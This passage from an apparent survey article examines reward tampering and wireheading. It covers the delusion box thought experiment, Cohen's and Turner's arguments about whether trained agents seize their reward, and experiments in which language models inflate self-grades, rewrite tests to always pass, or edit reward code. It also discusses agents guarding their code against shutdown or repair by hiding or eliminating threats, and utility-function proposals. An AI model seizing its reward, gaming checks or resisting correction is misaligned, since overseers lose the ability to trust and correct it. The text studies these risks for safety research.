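The argument is weaker on how $P$ gets so high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as the threshold requires, and they expect learning agents to end up behaving like agents that knew their environment from the start. But Orseau had shown a year earlier that AIXI with an infinite horizon may stop exploring too soon for that to happen, and an agent that never experiments with the box might never become confident that the box exists. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard also comments that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

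### Four agents and one box

Ring and Orseau ask whether the problem is specific to rewards. They give the box to four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

| Agent | What brings utility | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that meet the goal, once only | All, each half as much as the one before |
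| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next percept correctly | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as much of the prior weight as possible | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

The reward-seeking agent can exploit the delusion box most easily, because it can forge the reward and leave the rest of the percept alone. It therefore continues to see the world as it is. In experiments in the 1950s, rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains did so repeatedly, even instead of eating. Researchers now call reward tampering "wireheading" after the wire in the rats' brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box a precise analogy to those experiments for agents that have a reward signal. But Ring and Orseau point out that their agent, unlike a human drug user, keeps its reason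 and its information about the world.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward to forge, but it judges success by its percepts. Suppose its goal is to reach a mountain top, it recognises success by three particular camera images in a row, and the real climb takes ten steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the climb is worth at most $2^{-10}$. Programming the box to show the three images is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$. The agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. In general, if $k$ percepts would show success and real success takes $l$ steps, the threshold is $2^{k-l}$, so the agent needs less confidence to use the box when the real task takes longer.

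A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its percepts correctly, but in a complicated world it can predict few of them at first. With a universal prior, it makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it has learned a world $q$, so it can make about 1,000 errors in a world with a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$. But it needs only to learn that it is in some world with a box, which takes fewer errors because all such worlds together weigh more than any one of them. It can then program the box to send the same percept forever and predict it correctly every time.

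The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, minus the total prior weight of the programs that fit its history, so it gains by receiving percepts that contradict as many programs as possible. Suppose there are eight possible worlds with a prior weight of 1/8 each, and four of them contain a box. Once the agent learns that it has a box, the remaining weight is 1/2. If it then keeps using the box to fill its percepts with the output of its own program, it learns nothing more and the weight stays at 1/2, because all four remaining worlds would produce that output. If it looks at the inner environment instead, it can rule out three of the four and bring the weight down to 1/8.

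The box is therefore useless to this agent except as something to investigate, so the agent may try it now and then but will not use it constantly. Ring and Orseau argue this for the ideal version of the agent, which already knows which world it is in and chooses the actions that make its percepts most informative. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

Of the four, only the knowledge-seeker needs percepts that come from the inner environment. The other three need percepts with a certain property (a high reward, a sign of success, or predictability), and the box can produce that property on demand. Stricter rules about when an agent may change itself would not help. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. It would still use the box, as Ring and Orseau note, because doing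 so increases utility as the designers defined it.

### When the agent can lose its own code

So far nothing can harm the four agents, so they risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. The inner environment stores the code, but an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs it, so the agent is only partly embedded. An action now has three parts: a program for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for the agent's next code. The environment returns the code that will run next, which may differ from the agent's proposal.

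This change removes AIXI's assumption that its future self will still maximise the same sum. When Ring and Orseau's modified agent plans, it assumes that each later action will be whatever the code running at that time would choose. If a plan leads to damaged code, the agent expects that code to act badly from then on and values the plan accordingly.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its code is still the original code, and 0 otherwise. They argue that the optimal reward-seeking agent, given a delusion box, behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The reward-seeking agent sets the box to produce a reward of 1 while its original code is running, and the reward is 0 when other code is running. The two agents therefore give the same utility to the same futures, so they make the same choices.

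This equivalence holds under special conditions. The running code can be only one of two programs, the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The true reward must also reach the agent through the part of the percept it doesn't forge, so that cheating hides nothing from it. And both agents must know their environment from the start. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they don't prove it.

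The model has only two programs. If the environment could also replace the agent with a different program that set the box to 1 just as reliably, the reward-seeker would not object, but the survival agent would resist. The reward-seeker therefore values its code only because the code keeps the forged rewards coming. In a real machine, it would have the same reason to guard the hardware that did the forging, but it need not do so in the model because nothing in the inner environment can reach the box.

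Under these conditions, once the agent has seized its reward channel and set its rewards to the maximum, it makes every remaining choice to keep them there, and any person who might switch it off or repair it becomes a danger. The agent may also become very cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action, and then restores it. After enough experience, the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless or even useful.

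Unlike the reward-seeker, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a conflict, because using the box replaces their view of the world and they need that view to survive. A goal-seeker might first look for a safe state in which it could use the box undisturbed, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Or it might pursue its real goal, if that were less dangerous. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because learning about threats means receiving percepts that it cannot yet predict. Ring and Orseau think it will probably still find the box appealing.

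The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since damaged code would no longer choose informative actions. But it gains no utility from sitting intact in a safe place and seeing nothing new, so it has to keep interacting with the real environment. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. Hibbard objects that such an agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a way to keep agents with many different purposes from deluding themselves. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent might study a disease in great detail, but it would have no reason to cure anyone unless the cure taught it something.

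## Does the argument hold for every agent trained on reward?

AIXI and the reward-seeking agent with the delusion box maximise reward by definition. Engineers seldom build agents from such definitions. Instead, they train a neural network on rewards and use the network that results. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent that has to learn its goal from rewards will still try to control them. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the premise behind such arguments, on the grounds that training a network on reward need not make reward its goal.

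### A number on a box

In a thought experiment, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out from experience what its reward depends on. It might be the state of the world, as the designers hope the agent will conclude, or it might be the number in front of the camera. As long as nothing comes between the screen and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the agent's past data fit both.

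The agent can test whether reward depends on the state of the world or on the number the camera reads by writing a 1 on a sheet of paper and holding it up to the camera. Under the first hypothesis the paper should make no difference, and under the second the reward should jump to 1. The reward does jump, because the camera produces it, so the test refutes the hypothesis the designers wanted. Cohen and colleagues add that no observation can refute the other hypothesis. If an operator spots the paper and sends a 0, for example, the agent learns only that this way of controlling the number failed.

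Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent was already confident that it had a delusion box. Here the agent has a reason to find out. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the number hypothesis. Suppose 100 steps remain, ordinary work earns 0.6 a step, and the test takes one step, which earns 1 if the number hypothesis is right and nothing otherwise. Without the test, the agent expects a total of 60. With it, the agent gets 100 if the number hypothesis is right, because it can leave the paper in place, and 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 if it is wrong. The test pays when

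$$100p + 59.4(1-p) > 60$$

which holds once $p$ exceeds about 1.5%. With only two steps left, $p$ would have to exceed 43%.

### Six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen discusses one by one in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
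2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical process that delivers the reward.
4. A test that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and is cheap according to both.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
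6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will try to control its reward, and the last two imply that it will succeed even if people resist. Cohen concludes that such an agent would cause everyone to die if it plans over the long term.

Assumptions 2, 3 and 4 matter most because Cohen considers them the most likely to fail. Even by estimates that Cohen calls optimistic, there is only a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents whose developers ignore the argument, a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of them, and a 30% chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30%. For each of the other three assumptions, Cohen sees at most a 15% chance of failure in at least 10% of these agents. These estimates are personal judgements and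 are not based on data.

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on what the agent has to model. A program that has only ever played chess can explain its rewards by a world that is just a chessboard, where winning brings reward. The rival explanation includes a planet, a computer that simulates the game and a memory cell that records the result. If that takes 20 more bits to describe, AIXI's prior gives it about a millionth of the weight of the chessboard explanation, far below the 1.5% in the example. Cohen accepts that such a program would probably never consider tampering. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world has to model the planet anyway, so including the source of its reward makes the description only slightly longer.

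AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition. Whether it meets the third depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make AIXI follow almost any policy, so they could make it follow one that never tries the paper.

Some designs avoid the conclusion on purpose. An agent that cares only about the next few steps has little to gain from the test, as the 43% threshold shows, and an agent that has stopped learning cannot use the result. An agent that is pessimistic about whatever it does not understand may decline to experiment. Cohen has also proposed sealing an agent in a room with its operator for the length of each task, so that it cannot reach anything outside that would raise its reward. Cohen expects few developers to adopt such measures unless this argument worries them, because long-term planning and continual learning make agents more useful.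 Systems that imitate people are a different case, and Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

### Turner's objection

Turner's objection concerns what reward does in policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. The network gives a probability to each possible action, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters after seeing the reward. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the adjustment is

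$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability the network gave to action $a$ after history $h$, and $R$ is the reward that followed. The number $b$ is an average of recent rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Moving the parameters in the direction given by the last factor makes the action more probable. The update makes an action more likely in similar situations if it brought more reward than average, and less likely if it brought less.

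AIXI chooses an action by comparing expected rewards. In this formula, the training program applies reward as a multiplier after the action, and the network need not contain any estimate of reward.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so each press strengthens the computations that lead to tidying. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press buttons and would then tidy less. A robot that wants the rubbish put away can foresee this, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

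Training selects networks that get a lot of reward, but these networks need not seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Evolution likewise selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that their conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

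Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its operators and seize its reward, but knows of no reason to think that real training produces something closer and closer to AIXI. He allows that trained agents may care about reward as a weaker, secondary goal. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might seize the reward button even if it doesn't want reward, to stop anyone from changing its values.

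The essay also leaves open what happens when the training starts from a language model, as is now common. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and cheating before it receives its first reward. It may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen from the start, whereas Turner's robot learns about the button only after it has formed other habits.

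### Where the two arguments overlap

Cohen answers Turner with a different kind of task, in which an agent keeps facing new video games and gets 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to use early rewards to work out what each game rewards, then pursue that. Cohen calls this deliberate reward optimisation, and expects an agent that has learned the strategy to find it effective elsewhere too. Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, who mostly do not chase their brains' reward signals. People have innate drives that no reward taught them, so their behaviour is poor evidence about an agent that learns its goals from reward alone.

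The video games show that a broadly capable agent must be able to find out what brings reward, but not that it would choose reward over the task when the two conflict. A person can work out how a game keeps score and play hard for points without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard.

The two arguments cover partly different agents. Cohen's covers agents that plan far ahead using a learned model of the world, including a model of where their rewards come from. Turner's covers networks trained with policy-gradient methods, whether or not they plan. Both apply if this training produces a network that plans far ahead and learns from rewards as it operates. In that case, neither argument settles what goal the network will pursue, and experiments become relevant.

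### Agents that could reset their own needs

Because AIXI's definition and hypotheses determine whether it would tamper, experiments cannot test that, but they can test whether particular training methods produce agents that resemble AIXI. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found that agents can tamper without resembling AIXI.

Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. To help them learn, Metoyer gave them three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1, starts every attempt at 0.5 and can grow over time. The agent earns a reward whenever the sum of the squared needs, $D = \sum_k h_k^2$, falls:

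$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is the starting value of $D$ minus its final value. The starting value is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs. It can earn up to 1 more by reaching the goal, and this amount falls slightly the longer it takes.

In some runs, Metoyer added an action that set all three needs to zero. Although the reward was capped, agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs when this action was available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, with a locked corridor, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

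The trained agents earned about 0.7. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could have earned at least 1.46, counting later rewards slightly less, by resetting its needs once or twice and then reaching the goal. If AIXI knew this grid world, it would tamper briefly and then finish the task.

The trained agents did not become skilled at tampering either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in half of the door-and-key settings they used the reset less often than random choice would. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of attempts, probably because the reset had already given them the reward that would otherwise have guided them to the door. Metoyer summarizes the result as PPO failing to learn the task rather than learning to tamper.

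In one group of settings, agents without artificial needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding the reset as well cut it to 1. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised the number only to 3, while a penalty of 0.1 restored it to 20. Designers therefore cannot rely on a cap to protect a reward, even when the best policy under that reward would solve the task.

### Language models that grade themselves

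Tampering is the best policy in the experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026). Africa and Ting first suppose that tampering is always available and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions bring at most $r < 1$ on average. They prove that tampering is then better in every situation, however much or little the agent values the future. Each honest step loses at least $1 - r$ on average, and the agent can't make up the loss later because tampering would already earn the maximum reward at every later step.

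Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition the model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward. In a second it also graded itself, but the reward came from an external score. In a third it gave no grade.

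When the Llama model graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its real score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, the real score was about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its real scores by 0.92 when the grades were the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect, so ordinary overconfidence explains much of the inflation. The models inflated their grades much less on film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

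The models behaved roughly as a reward maximiser would, but they need not have had reward as a goal. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, REINFORCE made high grades more likely. Turner's account predicts the same outcome. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades, or do it more subtly.

### Altered tests and reward files

Researchers at Anthropic tested in 2024 whether a language model that had learned to exploit flaws in simple tasks would go on to alter its own reward. They trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable environments, then gave them a chance to rewrite the code for their reward. Some did so without any training on that step. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in under 1% of trials, but further training against such behaviour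 did not eliminate it.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) adds that the actual training did not use the files the models altered, so the edits brought them no extra reward. The experiment therefore shows that a habit of exploiting flaws can spread to a new kind of target. The low rate of tampering is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models mainly pursued reward, since an agent like AIXI would tamper whenever it expected to gain reward by doing so.

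Models tamper far more readily when training rewards it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), coding models could edit the tests that determined their reward, and during training they replaced the tests' checks with print commands that always passed. The researchers gave the models this access to study the behaviour, and they stress that production systems do not usually allow it. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four games with built-in loopholes that allowed exploits such as reward tampering and self-grading often learned to use them without being told to.

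### Changing what a model believes about its reward

A reward-seeking model's behaviour should depend on what it believes about reward, while a model that tampers out of habit should act much the same whatever it believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this difference to test o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at several points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training.

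The researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in training, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

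The same trend appeared in neutral coding style choices, where the grader preferred one convention and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training.

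These results count against the view that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to reward, but the behaviour they show is still quite different from AIXI's. In the promise test, the model could earn reward from the grader that rewarded completion by doing the task, so it did not have to choose between the two. It also had no reward channel to seize.

The test also cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its values. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the common view that o3 at this stage just sought reward on the current task, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself. AIXI would keep guarding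 its reward channel as long as it expected rewards, but a model that pleases its graders only to protect another goal has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that goal.

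## Does a utility function over observations remove the problem?

If an agent tampers because its goal is to receive a number, its designers could stop sending it the number. Dewey proposed this change to AIXI in *Learning What to Value* as a first remedy for reward tampering. The agent receives no rewards, so its percepts are just observations. Instead, the designers give it a function $U$ that assigns a score, or utility, to every complete history, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected score:

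$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \,U(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m)\; P(o_1 \ldots o_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m)$$

Here $P$ is the sum of program weights from AIXI's formula, now for observations without rewards. The only real change is that $U$ replaces the bracketed sum of rewards.

Such a $U$ is a history-based utility function. Dewey's name for agents that maximise it, "observation-utility maximisers", is slightly misleading because $U$ depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

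### How the history reveals tampering

Dewey expects an agent with a well-designed $U$ to leave its sensors alone. Tampering with a sensor takes actions, which are part of the history, so $U$ can give little weight to the sensor's later readings.

Suppose an agent has to warm a room and observes it only through a thermometer. The room has a 10% chance of being warm at the start. The thermometer reads "warm" 90% of the time in a warm room and 5% of the time in a cold one. Let $U$ be the probability that the room is warm, given the history.

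If the agent does nothing and the thermometer reads "warm", the score is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 0.67. If the agent first holds a lighter under the thermometer, it will read "warm" whether or not the room is warm, so the reading is no evidence about the room and the score stays at 0.1. If turning on the heater makes the room warm with probability 0.8, the expected score for doing so is 0.8, so the agent turns on the heater.

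The lighter cannot raise the expected score because this score, averaged over all the readings the agent might get, equals the probability that the room is warm. Only an action that changes that probability can change the expected score. But this holds only if $U$ accounts for the effect of a lighter on a thermometer. Suppose the designers did not think of lighters, so $U$ treats every reading as untampered and independent of the others. Three readings of "warm" in a row then raise the score from 0.1 to 0.998. An agent that has learned what a lighter does can produce those readings at will, and it expects a higher score from using the lighter than from heating the room.

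$U$ must therefore contain a way to infer the state of the world from actions and observations. The designers have to supply it before the agent has learned anything, and they cannot do so by listing histories, because even with only two possible actions and two possible observations, there are more than a trillion histories of 20 steps. The agent's predictions also improve with experience while $U$ does not change, so a capable agent may discover ways to fool its sensors that $U$ does not cover.

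Dewey proved that every agent can be described as maximising some history-based utility function, so having one guarantees very little about how an agent behaves. For any rule for choosing actions, we can define $U$ to be 1 if every action in the history is the one the rule would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The agent that maximises this $U$ follows the rule, even if the rule is to tamper at every opportunity.

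### Why the goal-seeking agent still deludes itself

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward either, yet they concluded in the same year that it would use the delusion box. This seems to contradict Dewey, but the two utility functions read different things. Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeker's utility as

$$u(h) = g(o_1, \ldots, o_{|h|})$$

which depends on the observations alone. In the mountain-top example, $g$ therefore gives the camera images the same value whether the agent climbed the mountain or forged them.

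The history contains the difference between the climb and the forgery, because the program for the box is part of the agent's action. A utility function that takes actions as input could therefore assign full utility to the climb and none to the forgery. Hibbard wanted to base utility on a learned model of the environment. He also requires the function to use both actions and observations, because the agent learns its model from both.

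Both conclusions are therefore correct for the functions they describe. But Dewey needs a $U$ that not only reads the actions but also identifies which of them tamper with the observations, and the designers of a real agent would not know every way it could fool its camera.

### Is the utility just a reward computed inside the agent?

When a draft of Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*, appeared in April 2011, several readers objected that the new agent was really a reward learner. In a Usenet discussion with the same title, Curt Welch argued that any machine that maximises expected utility needs a component to calculate that utility. It can therefore be seen as two machines, one that calculates a value and one that picks actions to maximise the first one's output. Welch concluded that Dewey's argument against reward maximisers applied to this machine too, because a sufficiently intelligent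 agent could modify the calculating hardware whether engineers counted it as part of the agent or part of the environment.

Tim Tyler, who had started the discussion, partly agreed. He thought such agents would probably tamper unless their designers took special care. But he saw an advantage in calculating utility inside the agent, because designers can then build in the goal directly, whereas a reward learner has to work it out from the signal.

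Hibbard gave a mathematical version of the objection on a mailing list the same month. If the reward is 0 at every step before the last, and the last reward equals the utility of the whole history, a reward maximiser would behave exactly like Dewey's agent. So if reward maximisers tamper, it seems Dewey's agent should tamper too.

Dewey replied that in the framework he was criticising, the environment sends the reward. If a formula fixes the reward instead, the agent is no longer a reward maximiser in that sense. Dewey's agent also compares futures using its current utility function, so replacing that function with a more generous one would not make the resulting future any better by the current one.

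In the thermometer example, suppose the agent could rewrite its scoring hardware to output 1 and leave the room cold. A well-designed $U$ still gives that future only 0.1, so Dewey's agent rejects it. An agent that maximises the hardware's output would choose it. The two agents could contain identical scoring hardware and differ only in how they plan, with Dewey's agent predicting the score $U$ gives a future and the other predicting the hardware's output in that future. Hibbard's equivalence assumes that the last reward always equals the utility, so it excludes the tampering under dispute. Welch's objection still has some force, because a formula cannot guarantee that engineers have built Dewey's agent and not the other one.

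According to the later paper *Utility versus Reward function*, rewards and utilities over histories are interchangeable if the agent's life is finite. If it is infinite, any bounded and discounted reward function has an equivalent bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions have no equivalent reward function. One example is a function that gives 1 to histories with infinitely many sunrises and 0 to all others. Rewards that each depend only on the history up to that step cannot always add up to this score.

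Tyler raised a different problem that Dewey's reply did not address. He asked how designers could tell such a system to maximise, say, temperature rather than a perception of temperature. In the thermometer example, a $U$ that does not account for lighters fails even if the scoring hardware is intact and the agent never considers changing it.

### Heinisch's two posts

In 2012, Anja Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), considered giving AIXI a utility function in *Universal agents and utility functions*. She compared AIXI to an agent that watches bars on a screen and wants them as high as possible, but cannot connect them to any pattern in the world. With a utility function, the agent would instead use the screen to learn about the patterns it should bring about. Heinisch considered this strictly safer than choosing rewards, but also strictly harder, because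 designers must specify the function in advance.

A physical machine would have to store its utility function in memory, where an accident, a programmer or the agent itself might change it. Heinisch compared three agents that know how their function will change:

- Agent 1 scores the whole future with its current function and acts as if it would always keep it.
- Agent 2 scores each future step with the function it will have at that step.
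- Agent 3 scores the whole future with the function it will have at the end.

Suppose each agent can swap its utility function for one that gives every future the maximum score. Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 2 accepts if its loss at the current step is smaller than its total later gain. For example, if the swap lowers its utility by 2 now and raises it from 0.6 to 1 at every later step, it accepts when more than five later steps remain. Agent 1's choice depends on whether its current utility function scores the contents of the part of memory that holds it.

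Heinisch favoured Agent 2 because Agent 3 tampers whenever it can and Agent 1 plans for opportunities it will not take. When a commenter asked why it would not tamper, she agreed that Agent 2 might well accept the swap.

Another commenter illustrated Agent 1's weakness with a game of two moves, each either A or B. The agent's current utility function gives 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB, but the values of AA and AB will swap between the moves. Agent 1 plays A, hoping for AA, but then plays B because the new function favors AB. The original function gives this result −1. A better agent would foresee the change and play B first, because it would then play B again and get a result worth 1.

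Commenters then sketched such an agent, which judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its later actions using the utility functions it will have then. Heinisch liked this proposal, though she said it was no longer really AIXI.

In a second post, in February 2013, Heinisch returned to the delusion box and proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not build one. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which a certain action builds a box, and have assigned that action a utility of 0 there. The agent then takes the action only if it is useful in other environments that the agent considers likely. This is a valid proof, but its assumption contains the hard part of the problem. (The designers can score environments separately because Heinisch uses a formula by Alex Mennen that gives each candidate program its own utility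 function.)

Heinisch gave an example of how designers could specify the utility function badly. With acts of heroism in mind, they might give high scores to histories in which the agent seems to rescue a princess. But the agent is much more likely to produce such a history by playing *Super Mario*.

### Utilities without an upper limit

AIXI's rewards lie within a fixed range, but a utility function can be unbounded. Designers might want to count every life saved equally, with no maximum. De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that an agent with an unbounded utility function and AIXI's range of hypotheses cannot compare its options.

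The difficulty resembles a lottery in which prize number $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and is worth $2^n$. Each of the infinitely many prizes adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. De Blanc showed that the same thing happens under two general assumptions. The first is that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that a program can calculate from the environment's description. The second is that, for any number, a program can find a finite sequence of percepts that guarantees a utility above it.

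For a numbered list of all programs, let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs on input 0. No program can calculate $B(n)$ for every $n$. For any function that a program can calculate, $B(n)$ is larger for infinitely many values of $n$.

For each $n$, de Blanc constructs an environment that first reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far, then sends percepts worth at least $B(n)$, whatever the agent does. A description of this environment needs only some fixed instructions and the position on the list of the program that outputs $B(n)$. The environment's probability is therefore at least $1/f(n)$ for some computable function $f$. For infinitely many $n$, $B(n)$ is at least $f(n)$, so each of these environments adds at least 1 to the expected utility. The agent cannot rule them out from experience, because they all fit its history so far.

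The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If the utility function also has no lower bound, the expected utility is undefined, by the same argument applied to large losses. In either case, the agent cannot rank its policies.

The simplest way to avoid this is to bound the utility function. If $U$ lies between 0 and 1, no policy's expected utility can exceed 1. Heinisch noted that an unbounded function is also safe if there are finitely many possible percepts and the agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, because it then scores only finitely many histories. She also considered drawing utilities from a number system that includes infinite and infinitely small quantities, so that an agent could compare infinite utilities.

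De Blanc's utility function depends only on perceptions, as the goal-seeking agent's does. De Blanc called this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

### What is a history worth if the hypothesis stops?

Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts, which leaves part of the probability missing. This causes little trouble when utility is a sum of rewards, because rewards that never arrive add nothing. A general utility function has no such default, so designers must decide how to interpret the missing probability, as Wyeth and Hutter show in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025).

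Martin and colleagues treat the probability missing from AIXI's predictions as the chance that the agent dies. On this interpretation, the designers have to assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and the agent takes an ordinary average of their utilities.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually matches a real chance of death. Their alternative interprets it as ignorance. The history continues, but the hypothesis gives no information about how. The missing probability could belong to any continuation, so the hypothesis stands for a whole set of probability distributions. To get a single number from this set, they use the Choquet integral, which for a utility function without negative values is

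$$\int_0^\infty \nu(U \ge b)\, db$$

where $\nu(U \ge b)$ is the probability the hypothesis $\nu$ gives to histories worth at least $b$, under the agent's policy. The integral equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set would give, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

For example, suppose only two histories are possible, one with utility 1 and the other with utility 0.2. A hypothesis gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, so a probability of 0.2 is missing. Both histories are worth at least 0.2, so the integral gives the first 0.2 of utility full weight. Only the better history is worth more, which adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, for a total of 0.44. Assigning the missing probability to the worse history gives the same result, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. On the death interpretation, the total would be 0.4 plus 0.2 times the utility the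 designers assigned to death.

The choice can reverse an agent's preferences. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

| Policy | Missing probability means death | Missing probability means ignorance |
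|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

On the death interpretation, the second policy earns only the rewards that arrive before the end, so the agent prefers action 1. On the ignorance interpretation, the history continues after the hypothesis stops, and the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, the smallest reward in this environment. Those rewards add another 2/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

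If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is an endless series of zeros, and the Choquet integral gives the same value as AIXI's usual reward sum. In general, though, the death interpretation is more flexible. For example, it lets designers make death worse than every possible way of living on, which the Choquet integral cannot represent.

An advantage of the Choquet integral is that a program can approximate it from below whenever it can approximate both the utility function and the probabilities from below. This is not generally true under the death interpretation if some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

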